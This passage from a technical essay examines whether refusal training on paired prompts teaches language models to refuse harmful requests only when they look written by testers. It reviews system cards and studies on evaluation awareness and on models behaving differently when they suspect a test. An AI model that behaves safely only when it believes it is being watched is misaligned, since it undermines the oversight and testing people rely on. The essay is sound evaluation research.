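| One-author pairs plus real benign prompts | 1 | 0 |
| All four combinations | 1 | 1 |

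Adding real benign prompts to one-author pairs lowers the score of every real request by half a point in both columns, because the −1 is now all in b instead of split between b and w_a. This makes real requests harder to refuse.

With mixed-source pairs, three features share a total weight of 2, and the harm feature's weight is only 2/3. The crossed design is the only one whose score doesn't change when the combined feature becomes available. Its harmful requests from real users require b + w_h ≥ 1, which forces w_h up to 2, so the other features need no weight.

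The tie in the third row holds only if harm and the combined feature are equally salient. As with artificiality in mixed-source pairs, the score is negative if the combined feature is more salient and positive if harm is.

### A failure that the usual tests miss

A model with the conjunction rule gets three of the four filing-cabinet prompts right. It refuses the tester's command to steal documents, and it answers the tester who wants to retrieve their own documents and the traveller whose key snapped. It gets the employee's prompt wrong, because it tells her how to get into her manager's cabinet.

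XSTest would catch a model that refuses anything artificial, but a model with the conjunction rule passes it. That model also passes any red-team test (in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses) as long as the attacks look written for the test. It answers ordinary user traffic when the developer replays it, and fails only on harmful requests from real users.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, describes a thorough set of refusal tests. Anthropic tests the model on harmful and benign prompts from the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model avoided facilitating harm on 96.34% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.09% of the benign ones. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes the user's messages.

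Matching the policy areas reveals whether a model refuses whole topics, but only harmful prompts that read like real use would reveal whether it follows the conjunction rule. When a language model performs a script, the result may still sound scripted, even if an expert designed the script carefully.

Anthropic reports that in several areas, Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or roleplay. Such framing makes the harm itself harder to recognise, so the conjunction rule isn't needed to explain these failures.

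### Reasons to expect harm alone

The scoring model starts from zero, but a language model has already learned a great deal before refusal training. Its pretraining text includes crime reports, court cases and forum quarrels, so it contains examples of harmful intentions in many styles besides the testers'. If the model already has a strong harm feature that works across styles, refusal training can attach refusal to that feature without creating a new one.

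Some base models refuse harmful requests even before they have been through instruction or safety training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often three of them refused 200 direct harmful requests from a benchmark: 97.5% for a Qwen model, 47.5% for a Llama model and 29.5% for a Ministral model. The paper suggests that developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or add safety examples to it.

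These results make it more plausible that a harm feature exists early on. But the 200 requests were benchmark prompts, so a base model with the conjunction rule could also have refused them. If developers wrote the safety examples they add to pretraining data, the model could start to link artificiality with refusal during pretraining.

Simplicity also favours harm alone, which needs one feature, while the conjunction rule needs two and a way to combine them. The scoring model ignores this difference because it supplies c ready-made. A network has to build c, and a newly built feature is probably less salient than an established one, which puts the score above zero. The false alarms, however, favour the conjunction rule, because they reward the model for building the combination. The strength of that reward depends on how often the model mistakes a real user's harmless request for a harmful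 one, which a capable model may do much less than 1% of the time.

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that real harmful requests get into training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists information from users among the model's training data sources, and some users ask for harmful things. In the theoretical limit, a single such request paired with a refusal turns the third row of the table into the fourth.

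The number of real harmful prompts in the training data matters. The imperfect harm feature described earlier gives false alarms on 9,800 harmless prompts from real users. If the developer adds 200 harmful ones, they make up 2% of the real prompts that trigger the feature, and a model that relies only on whether it triggers will still do better by answering. The developer would have to add about 9,800 harmful prompts before a real prompt that triggers the feature was as likely to be harmful as harmless. Far fewer would be enough if the feature responded by degrees, because the clearest harmful prompts would trigger it more strongly than the harmless ones.

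Chat logs include an earlier model's replies, and some of these may comply with harmful requests. If a developer uses such a conversation as an ordinary training example, it directly teaches the new model to comply with harmful requests from real users.

### How models treat harmful requests from real logs

The conjunction rule predicts that a model will handle harmful requests from real users worse than equally harmful ones written by testers. Developers' system cards report results for both kinds of request, but not for matched sets.

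OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) comes closest to a side-by-side comparison. OpenAI tested three models on toxic conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and on several of its own test sets. The figures are the percentage of responses without unsafe output.

| Test set | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal set | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Toxic WildChat conversations | 94.5 | 98 | 98 |
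| Challenging refusal set | 83 | 92 | 85 |
| Red-team set made for o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 51 |
| Red-team set made for deep research | 40 | 68 | 46 |

The models did slightly worse on the real conversations than on the standard set, but much better than on the challenging and red-team sets. A model that never refused real users would probably have scored far below 94.5% on these conversations, so this is some evidence against the crudest form of the conjunction rule.

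It is much weaker evidence about subtler requests, because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. For each category of harm, it took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. This selects the most blatant messages in the collection, which are probably the easiest to recognise as harmful. Some may be toxic without asking for anything a model would have to refuse. The employee's message about the grey cabinet contains no alarming words, so this method would never have selected it.

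WildChat's users are also unusual. They received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and, as Williams and colleagues describe, explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts. That condition gave people with something to hide a good reason not to take part.

In OpenAI's newer tests, difficulty distorts the comparison in the other direction. OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of challenging conversations from real traffic, after models had nearly reached the maximum score on its standard sets. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, avoided disallowed output in 98.7% of the conversations about nonviolent crime, 93.4% of those about violent crime and 70.8% of those about gore. Compared with the 99% on the old standard set, some of these scores could make it look as if models handle real requests badly.

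But OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, which lowers the scores no matter who wrote the prompts. For example, o3-mini gave safe responses to only 26% of the red-team set made for it. Scores on OpenAI's own sets range from 26% to 99%, which is wide enough to hide any effect of where the prompts came from.

Real requests are also hard to label. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the hate category of the Production Benchmarks, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. These translation requests don't violate OpenAI's policies, so the model was right to answer them.

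Prompts chosen for difficulty are also a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared several GPT-5 models to test predictions of whether each kind of disallowed output would become more or less common with a new release. For the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the challenging production prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the new model to replay a random sample of real conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

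A random sample avoids the selection problem, but its overall violation rate doesn't show how often the model fails on harmful requests. From such a sample, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns, including harmless ones. Assuming that only requests for harassment lead to violations, the model would fail on 8.6% of those requests if they make up one turn in 1,000, and on 86% if they make up one in 10,000.

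The rate also depends heavily on how OpenAI measures it. In the GPT-5.5 card three months earlier, OpenAI estimated about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. It has since changed its method so much that it considers the old and new estimates incomparable. It expects the two models to violate its content policies about equally often on average.

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from both production traffic and human red-teamers, and also refuses fewer harmless requests. If Astra's safety training had only strengthened the conjunction rule, the gains on red-team prompts would probably have carried over poorly to production requests. They may have carried over because the model bases its responses on harm, but Astra may also have been trained on similar production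 requests. In that case, the training data included the fourth combination, which the pairs lack, and the result is weak evidence about what pairs teach without it.

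## Testing whether refusal depends on a prompt looking like a test

The harmful prompts developers take from real traffic differ from the testers' prompts in difficulty as well as origin, so comparing the two can't show whether a model's refusals depend on how artificial a prompt looks. A better test would change only how artificial each request looks, using both harmful and harmless requests.

### Four refusal rates

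Suppose a researcher collects some harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each, then writes every request in two styles: as a tester would put it and as a user would type it. This gives the same four combinations as the filing-cabinet table. If R is the share of prompts that the model refuses in each combination, and "natural" means written as a user would type it, the quantities of interest are

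effect on harmful prompts = R(harmful, artificial) − R(harmful, natural)

effect on benign prompts = R(benign, artificial) − R(benign, natural)

difference = effect on harmful prompts − effect on benign prompts

Each simple rule predicts its own pattern, shown here in percentage points.

| Rule | Effect on harmful prompts | Effect on benign prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
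| Refuse if artificial | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Refuse only if harmful and artificial (the conjunction rule) | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Refuse if harmful or artificial | 0 | +100 | −100 |

No single column is enough to identify the rule a model follows. The difference is zero both for a model that refuses harmful prompts and for one that refuses anything artificial. The effect on harmful prompts is the same for a model that follows the conjunction rule as for one that ignores harm.

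Percentage points can also mislead when a model's refusal rates lie between 0 and 100. Suppose the refusal score from the earlier sections determines the probability of refusal through the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and an artificial look adds exactly 1 to every score. A harmful prompt with a score of 0 goes from a 50% chance of refusal to 73%, a rise of 23 points. A benign prompt with a score of −4 goes from 1.8% to 4.7%, a rise of 3 points. The rises differ by 20 points because the same change in score moves the probability further near 50%, not because the model responds specially to harm and an artificial look together.

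One remedy is to compare changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to answers. In this model the log-odds equal the score, so they rise by 1 for both prompts and the difference between the two changes is 0. Using benign prompts close to the boundary, as good twins are, also helps, because we learn little from prompts that no model would refuse.

The measurement needs a fair number of prompts. With 200 unrelated prompts in each combination, and refusal rates of 90% and 80% on the harmful ones and 5% on the benign ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. Using the same requests in both styles reduces this margin, because much of the random variation comes from which requests are in each set.

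Even a clear result would describe only the finished model. To find out whether training on twin prompts had made refusal depend on a prompt looking like a test, the researcher would have to measure the four rates before and after that training.

### Why both properties have to vary

Devbunova ran a crossed experiment on a related question, whether her probes recognise evaluations or only exam formats. In the usual training data, exam questions and chat messages differ in both context (evaluation or real use) and format (rigid template or free text), so a probe can succeed by learning either.

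She built a dataset with all four combinations. The exam questions came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the chat messages were the first messages in ShareGPT conversations. For real use in exam format, she had the language model DeepSeek-V3 turn user messages into multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. For evaluation in free text, she took the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

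She trained one probe on the usual two combinations and a second on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Trained on two combinations | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in exam format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The first probe relied on format, which matches the scoring model's result for mixed-source pairs when two features coincide and one is much more salient. The probe still classified almost all user messages as real use after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without a template, so tone alone was not enough to make it classify them as tests.

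Crossing accounts for only part of the drop from 94.5% to 7.2%. The second probe's training data included other user messages in exam format, while the first probe's included none. The second probe could also identify evaluations partly by prompt length rather than context. Devbunova matched the lengths of the exam questions and the user messages, but the MuTual lines were shorter and the reformatted messages slightly longer. Short prompts in the combined data were therefore more likely to belong to an evaluation, whatever their format.

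The sources also still differed, since every example of real use came from ShareGPT and every free-text evaluation prompt came from MuTual. The MuTual prompts are the first lines of everyday dialogues and contain nothing that marks them as part of a test, so a probe that classifies them all correctly has probably learned to recognise MuTual.

Results on the harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench support that reading. Neither the first probe nor the second classified any of them as evaluation. Crossing context with format stopped the second probe from relying on exam templates, but it didn't teach the probe what red-team prompts look like. Similarly, if refusal data varies only one mark of artificiality, such as the standalone command, the model can still use the others.

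Nayan and colleagues repeated the test on Devbunova's 5,733 prompts by asking models to classify them rather than by training probes. The best AUROC across 32 valid runs was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified exam questions well but misclassified almost every user message in exam format. How well a model recognised tests among ordinary transcripts didn't predict how well it did on these prompts.

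These results concern only recognition, in small and medium-sized open models. Other studies have measured refusal.

### Telling a model that it is taking a safety test

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how often four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters refused prompts. They used 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and compared refusal rates with and without a short note before each prompt.

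The table gives the average rise in refusal for each note, in percentage points.

| What the note told the model | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation, scored by a red-team review | +13.8 | +3.9 | +9.9 |
| The same, written as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 |
| An AI safety team logs and reviews responses | +7.1 | +1.8 | +5.3 |
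| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 | +2.1 |

The first note raised refusal of harmful prompts in all 24 combinations of model and language. The last two notes are useful to compare because both mention logging and neither contains a word like "test" or "evaluation". Mentioning the safety team added 4.6 points to refusal of harmful prompts, so the models were responding to more than the mention of logging.

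A model that refused anything test-like would have refused many more of the benign prompts. The pattern is closer to the conjunction rule, but it also fits the weaker explanation that the note makes the model somewhat more cautious about everything. That would mostly affect prompts the model was already close to refusing.

The harmful and benign prompts were not twins, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The benign ones were translations of Dolly's general instructions, few of which are near the boundary between benign and harmful. In the five Indian languages, refusal of benign prompts rose from 6.9% to 11.3%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.7. Refusal of harmful prompts rose by 14.4 points, which multiplies the odds by at least 1.8 whatever the starting rate. On these pooled figures, an equal increase in caution on every prompt could account for most of the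 difference between the two increases. Garg and colleagues report that the effect on the odds was larger for harmful prompts in each of the four models, which suggests that caution alone does not quite explain the whole difference.

The contrast in percentage points is sharper in English, with a rise of 10.6 on harmful prompts and 1.1 on benign ones. Translation can't explain the English result, but it could have affected the others, since Claude Opus translated the harmful prompts and IndicTrans2, a dedicated translation system, translated the benign ones.

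Another language model labelled the refusals without being shown which note the prompt carried. Its labels agreed well with those of a second model and of native speakers, except in Telugu, where agreement with the native speaker was much lower.

### Real, graded and hypothetical requests

If models refuse more when a prompt looks like a test, telling them that the request is real should make them refuse less. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, telling them either that the request was a test or that it was real, and used a language model to judge the responses.

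Without any added framing, the models complied with 18.0% of the prompts. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, which agrees with the results from Garg and colleagues. But telling them that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2%. If refusal depended only on how much a prompt looks like a test, compliance should have risen in that case. Extra text alone doesn't explain the falls either, because average compliance was 18.1% with two other framings.

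A simpler explanation for the second fall is that fulfilling a request does more damage if someone will actually use the instructions. A model with a good harm feature should therefore refuse more often when the situation is real, and should rate a request as less dangerous when it classifies the request as an exercise.

Some of the other results support this. Describing the request as a hypothetical situation raised compliance in a few models, by as much as 30.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. Nayan and colleagues also gave a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 2,587 pairs of prompts that described the same task as real or as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% of the real versions to 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, while mentions of a possible test in the model's written reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous responses, and compliance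 hardly changed.

Nayan and colleagues also shifted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment. Shifting them towards "evaluation" raised compliance with harmful prompts by 7.5 points, and shifting them towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. In this model, treating a prompt as a test therefore made refusal less likely.

Models that were better at telling evaluation transcripts from real ones changed their compliance less when harmful requests were reframed. The rank correlation was −0.79 and stayed almost as strong after the researchers controlled for model size. Being good at recognising tests evidently doesn't make a model's refusals depend on whether a prompt looks like a test, though better general training could have produced both the recognition and the consistency.

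The size of these effects depends heavily on the choice of judge. When Nayan and colleagues counted refusals by stock phrases, the two falls in compliance shrank to about half a point each. Xue and colleagues used the same kind of count in their fine-tuning experiments, so it may have hidden some changes there too.

These experiments can't show whether the "real" and "graded" statements affect harmful and benign prompts differently, because Nayan and colleagues didn't add the statements to the benign prompts. They included 120 benign prompts, but ran identical copies of them to measure how much the results varied by chance.

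### What the model thinks the test is for

The contradictory results make more sense if models distinguish between kinds of test. Someone testing whether a model can follow complicated instructions wants it to answer, while someone testing its safety wants it to refuse.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, looked for this distinction in the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B. They chose 55 harmful prompts that drew suspicion in the model's reasoning especially often, collected 500 responses to each, and used a language model to sort the responses by what they mentioned.

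| Suspicion in the model's reasoning | Share of responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, purpose not stated | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Refusal was more than twice as common when the model suspected a safety test as when it suspected no test, but only 8 points higher when it suspected a capability test. The prompts could explain part of the gap, because more alarming ones may provoke both refusal and suspicion of a safety test. But when Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same prompt, compliance was still 32.1 points higher when the model suspected a capability test than when it suspected a safety test.

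Even then, cause and effect are unclear, because a model already inclined to refuse may go on to describe the user as testing its limits. To check, the researchers took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, inserted a sentence about one kind of test or the other, and let the model continue. In their main comparison, the gap between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the model's ability to refuse was 21.9 points. The general pattern recurred in OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

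Zhuang and Aranguri are inconsistent about the direction of this gap. They write in their results that the sentences about capability lower compliance, but in their discussion that these sentences lower refusal. The discussion matches the rest of their findings and their conclusion, so the results probably mislabel refusal rates as compliance rates. The experiment is good evidence that the stated purpose of a test affects refusal, but somewhat weaker evidence about which purpose has which effect. It also used no benign prompts.

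So "looks like a test" is too broad a description of the shortcut that twin prompts might teach. Prompts that testers write for refusal data look like safety tests, and a model trained on them could react differently to a prompt that looks like an exam question. Garg and colleagues specifically announced a safety evaluation in their note, whereas the grader in Nayan and colleagues' framing could have been assessing anything.

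### A statement about testing and artificial wording

None of these studies varied how artificial a request's wording was and then counted refusals. Garg and colleagues added a note to each prompt without changing its wording, so the versions without the note still looked as if they had been written for a dataset.

A language model can follow instructions, and a note announcing that a red team will score the response works much like an instruction to be careful. A model trained only on real conversations might therefore react to the note even if it had never linked artificial wording with refusal. A model could also refuse because a prompt is a bare imperative with clean grammar, without ever representing the prompt as a test. In that case, adding a note wouldn't show whether the model had learned this shortcut.

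The existing natural evidence on wording concerns prompts that look like attacks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic investigated why its models refused reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, a problem the UK AI Security Institute had pointed out. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of such requests, while Claude 4.5 models refused around 60%. Anthropic concluded that the model gave too much weight to language common in jailbreaks, such as explaining in advance why a request is legitimate.

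An analysis of the model's internal features suggested that it classified these requests as harmful or manipulative. If so, the wording affected refusal of benign prompts through the harm feature, but a researcher could not tell this from refusal rates alone. The wording is also almost the opposite of the artificial style in refusal datasets, because these users gave a lot of background.

Rewriting a harmful prompt to sound natural raises the same difficulty, because the reasons and details a user would add can change how harmful the request seems. The employee's message about her manager's cabinet sounds more natural than the tester's command partly because she never calls it stealing. If a model refuses the command but answers her, it may have failed to recognise the harm in her message. The researcher can attribute the difference to artificiality only if people rate both versions as equally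 harmful.

### Components that serve both recognition and refusal

Even if a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, the suspicion may not be what causes the refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, some of the same internal components contribute to both the suspicion and the refusal. When those components are less active, the model mentions tests less and refuses less.

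Refusal fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even among responses that never mentioned a test, so the loss of stated suspicion can't explain that drop. Across all SorryBench responses, Feng and colleagues estimate that this loss accounts for only 4–10% of the fall in refusal, with a margin of error that includes zero. About half of the fall comes from the components' direct contribution to refusal. The remaining 39–47% could reflect unstated suspicion or other internal changes, which the experiment can't separate.

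An earlier section noted that the directions for harm and artificiality inside a model may not be at right angles. These results suggest that refusal and test recognition may also overlap, at least in one model. This might be because a prompt that seems designed to provoke a bad response is a reason both to suspect a test and to refuse, so a single component that responds to provocation would serve for both.

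The overlap complicates a popular method in which researchers suppress a model's internal signs of test recognition to estimate how it would behave in real use. If this also removes some of the model's tendency to refuse, its refusals will seem to depend more on recognising tests than they do.

When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's representations of evaluation during automated audits, the model's cooperation with misuse increased modestly. The system card gives two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests indicate, or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this with real users.

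On the second interpretation, what leads the model to write "test" in its reasoning matters more than the word itself. If the employee's message made the model suspect a test, and it refused for that reason, she would still get no help with the cabinet. The protection would fail only for harmful requests that look too ordinary to arouse suspicion, so the question is again whether refusal depends on artificial wording.

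### Whether training created the link

Models get better at recognising tests during training, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that refusal data is the cause. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised AUROC on their transcript test by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family of models. Some of that gain may come only from tuned models being better at answering the researchers' question.

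Because OLMo 3 was released openly, Feng and colleagues could compare versions saved after three later stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training (which teaches the model to favour the better of two responses), and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the model mentioned tests about equally often after the first two stages and substantially more often after the third.

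If this suspicion came mainly from imitating refusals, we would expect most of it to be present after supervised fine-tuning. But the comparison included no version from before that stage, so supervised fine-tuning may have introduced the suspicion and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The measure also counts only what the model writes, so a model that reasons at greater length may score higher because it has more opportunities to mention a test, even if it recognises tests no better. The comparison also didn't examine whether refusal came to depend more on suspicion from one stage to the next.

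Feng and colleagues suggest that a model in reinforcement learning may learn to anticipate what its evaluators will reward, and become aware of evaluation as a by-product. Twin prompts could contribute to this if they are part of the reinforcement learning. In mixed-source pairs, every harmful prompt comes from a tester, so the reasoning "this looks like a safety test, so I should refuse" always leads to the rewarded response. Because the reward depends only on the response, training on these pairs doesn't favour a model that reasons about harm instead. The same test-based reasoning fails on one-author pairs, because it leads the model to refuse every benign twin as well.

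Anthropic reports a related suspicion in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The company had stopped using some kinds of training data, including scenarios that tempt a model into serious misconduct, because it thought they had made an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, too aware of evaluations. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often, but the rate rose during training and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level.

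Anthropic couldn't fully determine the cause, but it suspected that part of the rise came from training the model to think more carefully about users' motives. When a prompt seems designed to draw out a bad response, one plausible motive is to test the model, and a model that inferred this would always be correct in a dataset of testers' prompts.

This explanation would apply to one-author pairs too. A model could reasonably infer that a neat question about opening one's own filing cabinet came from a tester, and still answer it. The pairs penalise that suspicion only if it leads the model to refuse.

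The later cards add other possible sources of evaluation awareness. Anthropic monitored internal features of this awareness during Claude Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning, and one class of these features was active for genuine reasons in about one transcript in a thousand. Some of these transcripts came from training against sycophancy, where the model had to continue a long and increasingly emotional conversation. Others came from broken tasks, such as an empty database or a false theorem that the model had to prove. None of these situations requires a harmful prompt, so a developer could build perfectly matched refusal data and still end up with a model that shows evaluation awareness.

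According to the card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested less often than the three recent Claude models it was compared with, and Anthropic didn't know why. Its ability to recognise tests had not fallen. The UK AI Security Institute gave a pre-release version pairs of real deployment data and a synthetic reproduction, and when asked which was which, the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one of the institute's own evaluations, where the model wasn't asked such a question, Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test 9.8% of the time.

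Anthropic also looked for thoughts that an early version of Opus 5 had represented internally but not written down. In some transcripts the model represented a task as having a grader although the prompt mentioned none, and in others it represented the user as attempting manipulation but didn't write this down. Anthropic selected the transcripts because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens. Still, a developer can't rule out dependence on test-likeness by searching a model's reasoning for the word "test", and would have to compare refusal rates.

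## How to build the datasets

If a model's refusals depend on how artificial a prompt looks, its developer has to change the training data. The simplest change is to have testers write the pairs differently. The developer can also add real prompts, or train the model directly to respond the same way to two wordings of a request.

### One tester, two prompts, random order

Each tester writes both prompts in a pair, and a coin toss decides which one comes first. The random order reduces edit traces, such as the word "legally" in benign prompts. When a benign prompt comes first, the tester has no harmful prompt to contrast it with and less reason to add the word. Many benign prompts therefore lack it, and the model has to learn to answer those too. It helps to withhold the second instruction until the tester has finished the first prompt, because otherwise they may write the benign prompt with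 its harmful twin in mind.

XSTest nearly follows this procedure, but the safe prompt always came first. Röttger and colleagues wrote every prompt as a question, so a model can't infer the label from sentence type, as it could with the political pairs that matched a question with a command.

This takes little more than the testers' time and needs no user data. But every prompt in the set is artificial, so if a model has learned to answer anything that sounds like a real user, the pairs contain no counterexamples. They also cover only the harms that testers think of.

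### Starting from a real prompt

A developer can instead take a message that somebody typed and change only what makes it harmful or harmless. The traveller's message about a snapped key might become "flatmate's passport is in her filing cabinet and she's flying thursday. any way in without her noticing?" The employee's message could be made harmless by saying that her manager is out until 2 and has asked her to fetch the file from a cabinet whose lock has jammed. Both new twins keep the lower case, hurry and personal detail of the originals.

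The dataset has to contain as many harmful prompts edited to be benign as benign prompts edited to be harmful, which is hard because real harmful requests are scarce. Suppose the developer has 1,000 real benign prompts and 200 real harmful ones, and edits each to make its twin. Of the 1,200 edited prompts, 1,000 are now harmful, so a model that can detect editing can guess the label correctly 83% of the time. Editing only 200 of the benign prompts removes that clue but leaves 800 prompts without a twin.

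This procedure also needs access to user data and editors who can match the way users write. Inserting "steal" into a casual message, for example, makes it sound like a tester wrote it. Even in a well-edited prompt, the harm is one the editor imagined, so these prompts are a substitute for real harmful requests and may miss what people actually ask for.

### Letting one model rewrite everything

If the developer already has harmful prompts from testers and benign ones from real users, having one language model rewrite them all would give both sets the same style, much like pairs written by one author.

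Rewriting both sides in a shared style would also move them away from real usage. The traveller's message might become "How can I open a filing cabinet with a broken key without damaging it?", which leaves out the passport and the mention of Thursday. The model would then train on no prompts that sound like its users. Rewriting can also change the label. If the rewriter drops "so she can't tell" from the employee's message, a refusal is no longer clearly the right target. A shared style also doesn't hide differences in subject matter between the two sources.

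For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral 8x7B to write both the harmful and the benign prompts. The model generated harmful "seed" prompts, then rewrote each into five that should be harmless but sound alarming. They chose Mixtral because it had fewer safety restrictions than models such as GPT-4, which wouldn't write the seeds.

A model that edits prompts can leave traces of its edits. In Cui and colleagues' first attempts, Mixtral kept moving crimes into fiction, so that stealing a car became stealing a car in a film, and it kept adding words such as "safe" and "legal". They then told it to do neither. That removes the traces they noticed, but a classifier may find others.

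Three language models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. Compared with expert labels, the vote passed 16% of toxic prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 rewrites are toxic, the vote accepts 16 of those and 864 safe ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts are toxic. The rejected rewrites went into the toxic set, so signs of rewriting alone don't identify a prompt as safe.

### Filling all four combinations

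None of these procedures alone gives the model a real harmful request to refuse. In the scoring model, only the crossed design kept its score for such requests when a combined feature was available. Experimental evidence also supports filling every combination, although it concerns jailbreak framing rather than artificiality.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, which contains harmful and benign prompts in both plain and jailbreak styles. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset. All figures are percentages.

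| Safety data added | Plain harmful prompts answered | Harmful jailbreaks answered | Jailbreak-style benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Harmful prompts in both styles | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Plain prompts, harmful and benign | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts, harmful and benign | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| All four combinations | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Each model trained on a partial dataset was weak on a combination its dataset lacked. The third row is the closest to ordinary refusal training. That model was trained on tens of thousands of plain harmful prompts, with plain benign ones for contrast, and still answered more than half of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are built to get past refusals, so a change from a tester's wording to a user's is probably easier for a model to handle. Still, the comparison shows that refusal learned in one style doesn't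 necessarily carry over to another.

Now suppose a developer has these prompts for a refusal set:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by testers** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **From real users** | 200 | 1,000 |

Half of the testers' prompts are harmful, but only a sixth of the real users' are, so provenance still predicts the label. The developer can correct this by multiplying the loss on each real harmful prompt by a weight:

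weight = target count / actual count = 1,000 / 200 = 5

The 200 prompts now contribute as much to the total loss as 1,000 would, and both rows are half harmful. Showing the model each of the 200 prompts five times as often has about the same effect.

The developer could also throw away 800 of the testers' harmful prompts, which would make both rows one-sixth harmful without any weights. To compare the two options, we can use the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give an average with the same random error:

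effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

When 200 of the developer's 1,200 harmful prompts get a weight of 5, the harmful prompts have an effective size of 2,000² / (1,000 + 200 × 25), or about 667. This is less than 1,200 because those 200 prompts carry half the total weight. Weighting is still better than throwing prompts away, which leaves 400.

### Why a weight doesn't add variety

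A weight of 5 makes each of the 200 messages count five times as much in training. Suppose one real harmful request in 200 involves getting into a colleague's files. The chance that a random sample of 200 contains no such request is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000 different requests, it would be 0.7%. Weighting the sample of 200 leaves the chance at 37% because it adds no new requests.

Weighting also multiplies mistakes. If 20 of the 200 are really harmless, they count as 100 examples of refusing a real user's reasonable request.

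The effect of the weight fades with long training, too. Once the model classifies a prompt correctly by a wide margin, the logistic loss on it is close to e^(−s), where s is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Multiplying by 5 gives

5 · e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln 5))

so the weight acts like a demand for about 1.6 extra points of margin. Early in training, when scores are near zero, that is a lot. Later, when they are large, it hardly matters. The timing suits this problem fairly well, since the conjunction rule is most likely in a model whose training stopped early.

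The weight of 5 balances only these 3,200 prompts. If the developer mixes them with 98,000 harmless conversations from real users, the weight needed to make real prompts half harmful rises to 99,000 / 200, or 495. At that weight, training would depend too heavily on 200 particular messages, so it would be much better to find more harmful prompts from real users.

### What existing datasets contain

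Published datasets have the same gap. The table counts prompts by combination, with "written" covering testers, crowd workers and language models.

| Dataset | Harmful, written | Benign, written | Harmful, real | Benign, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
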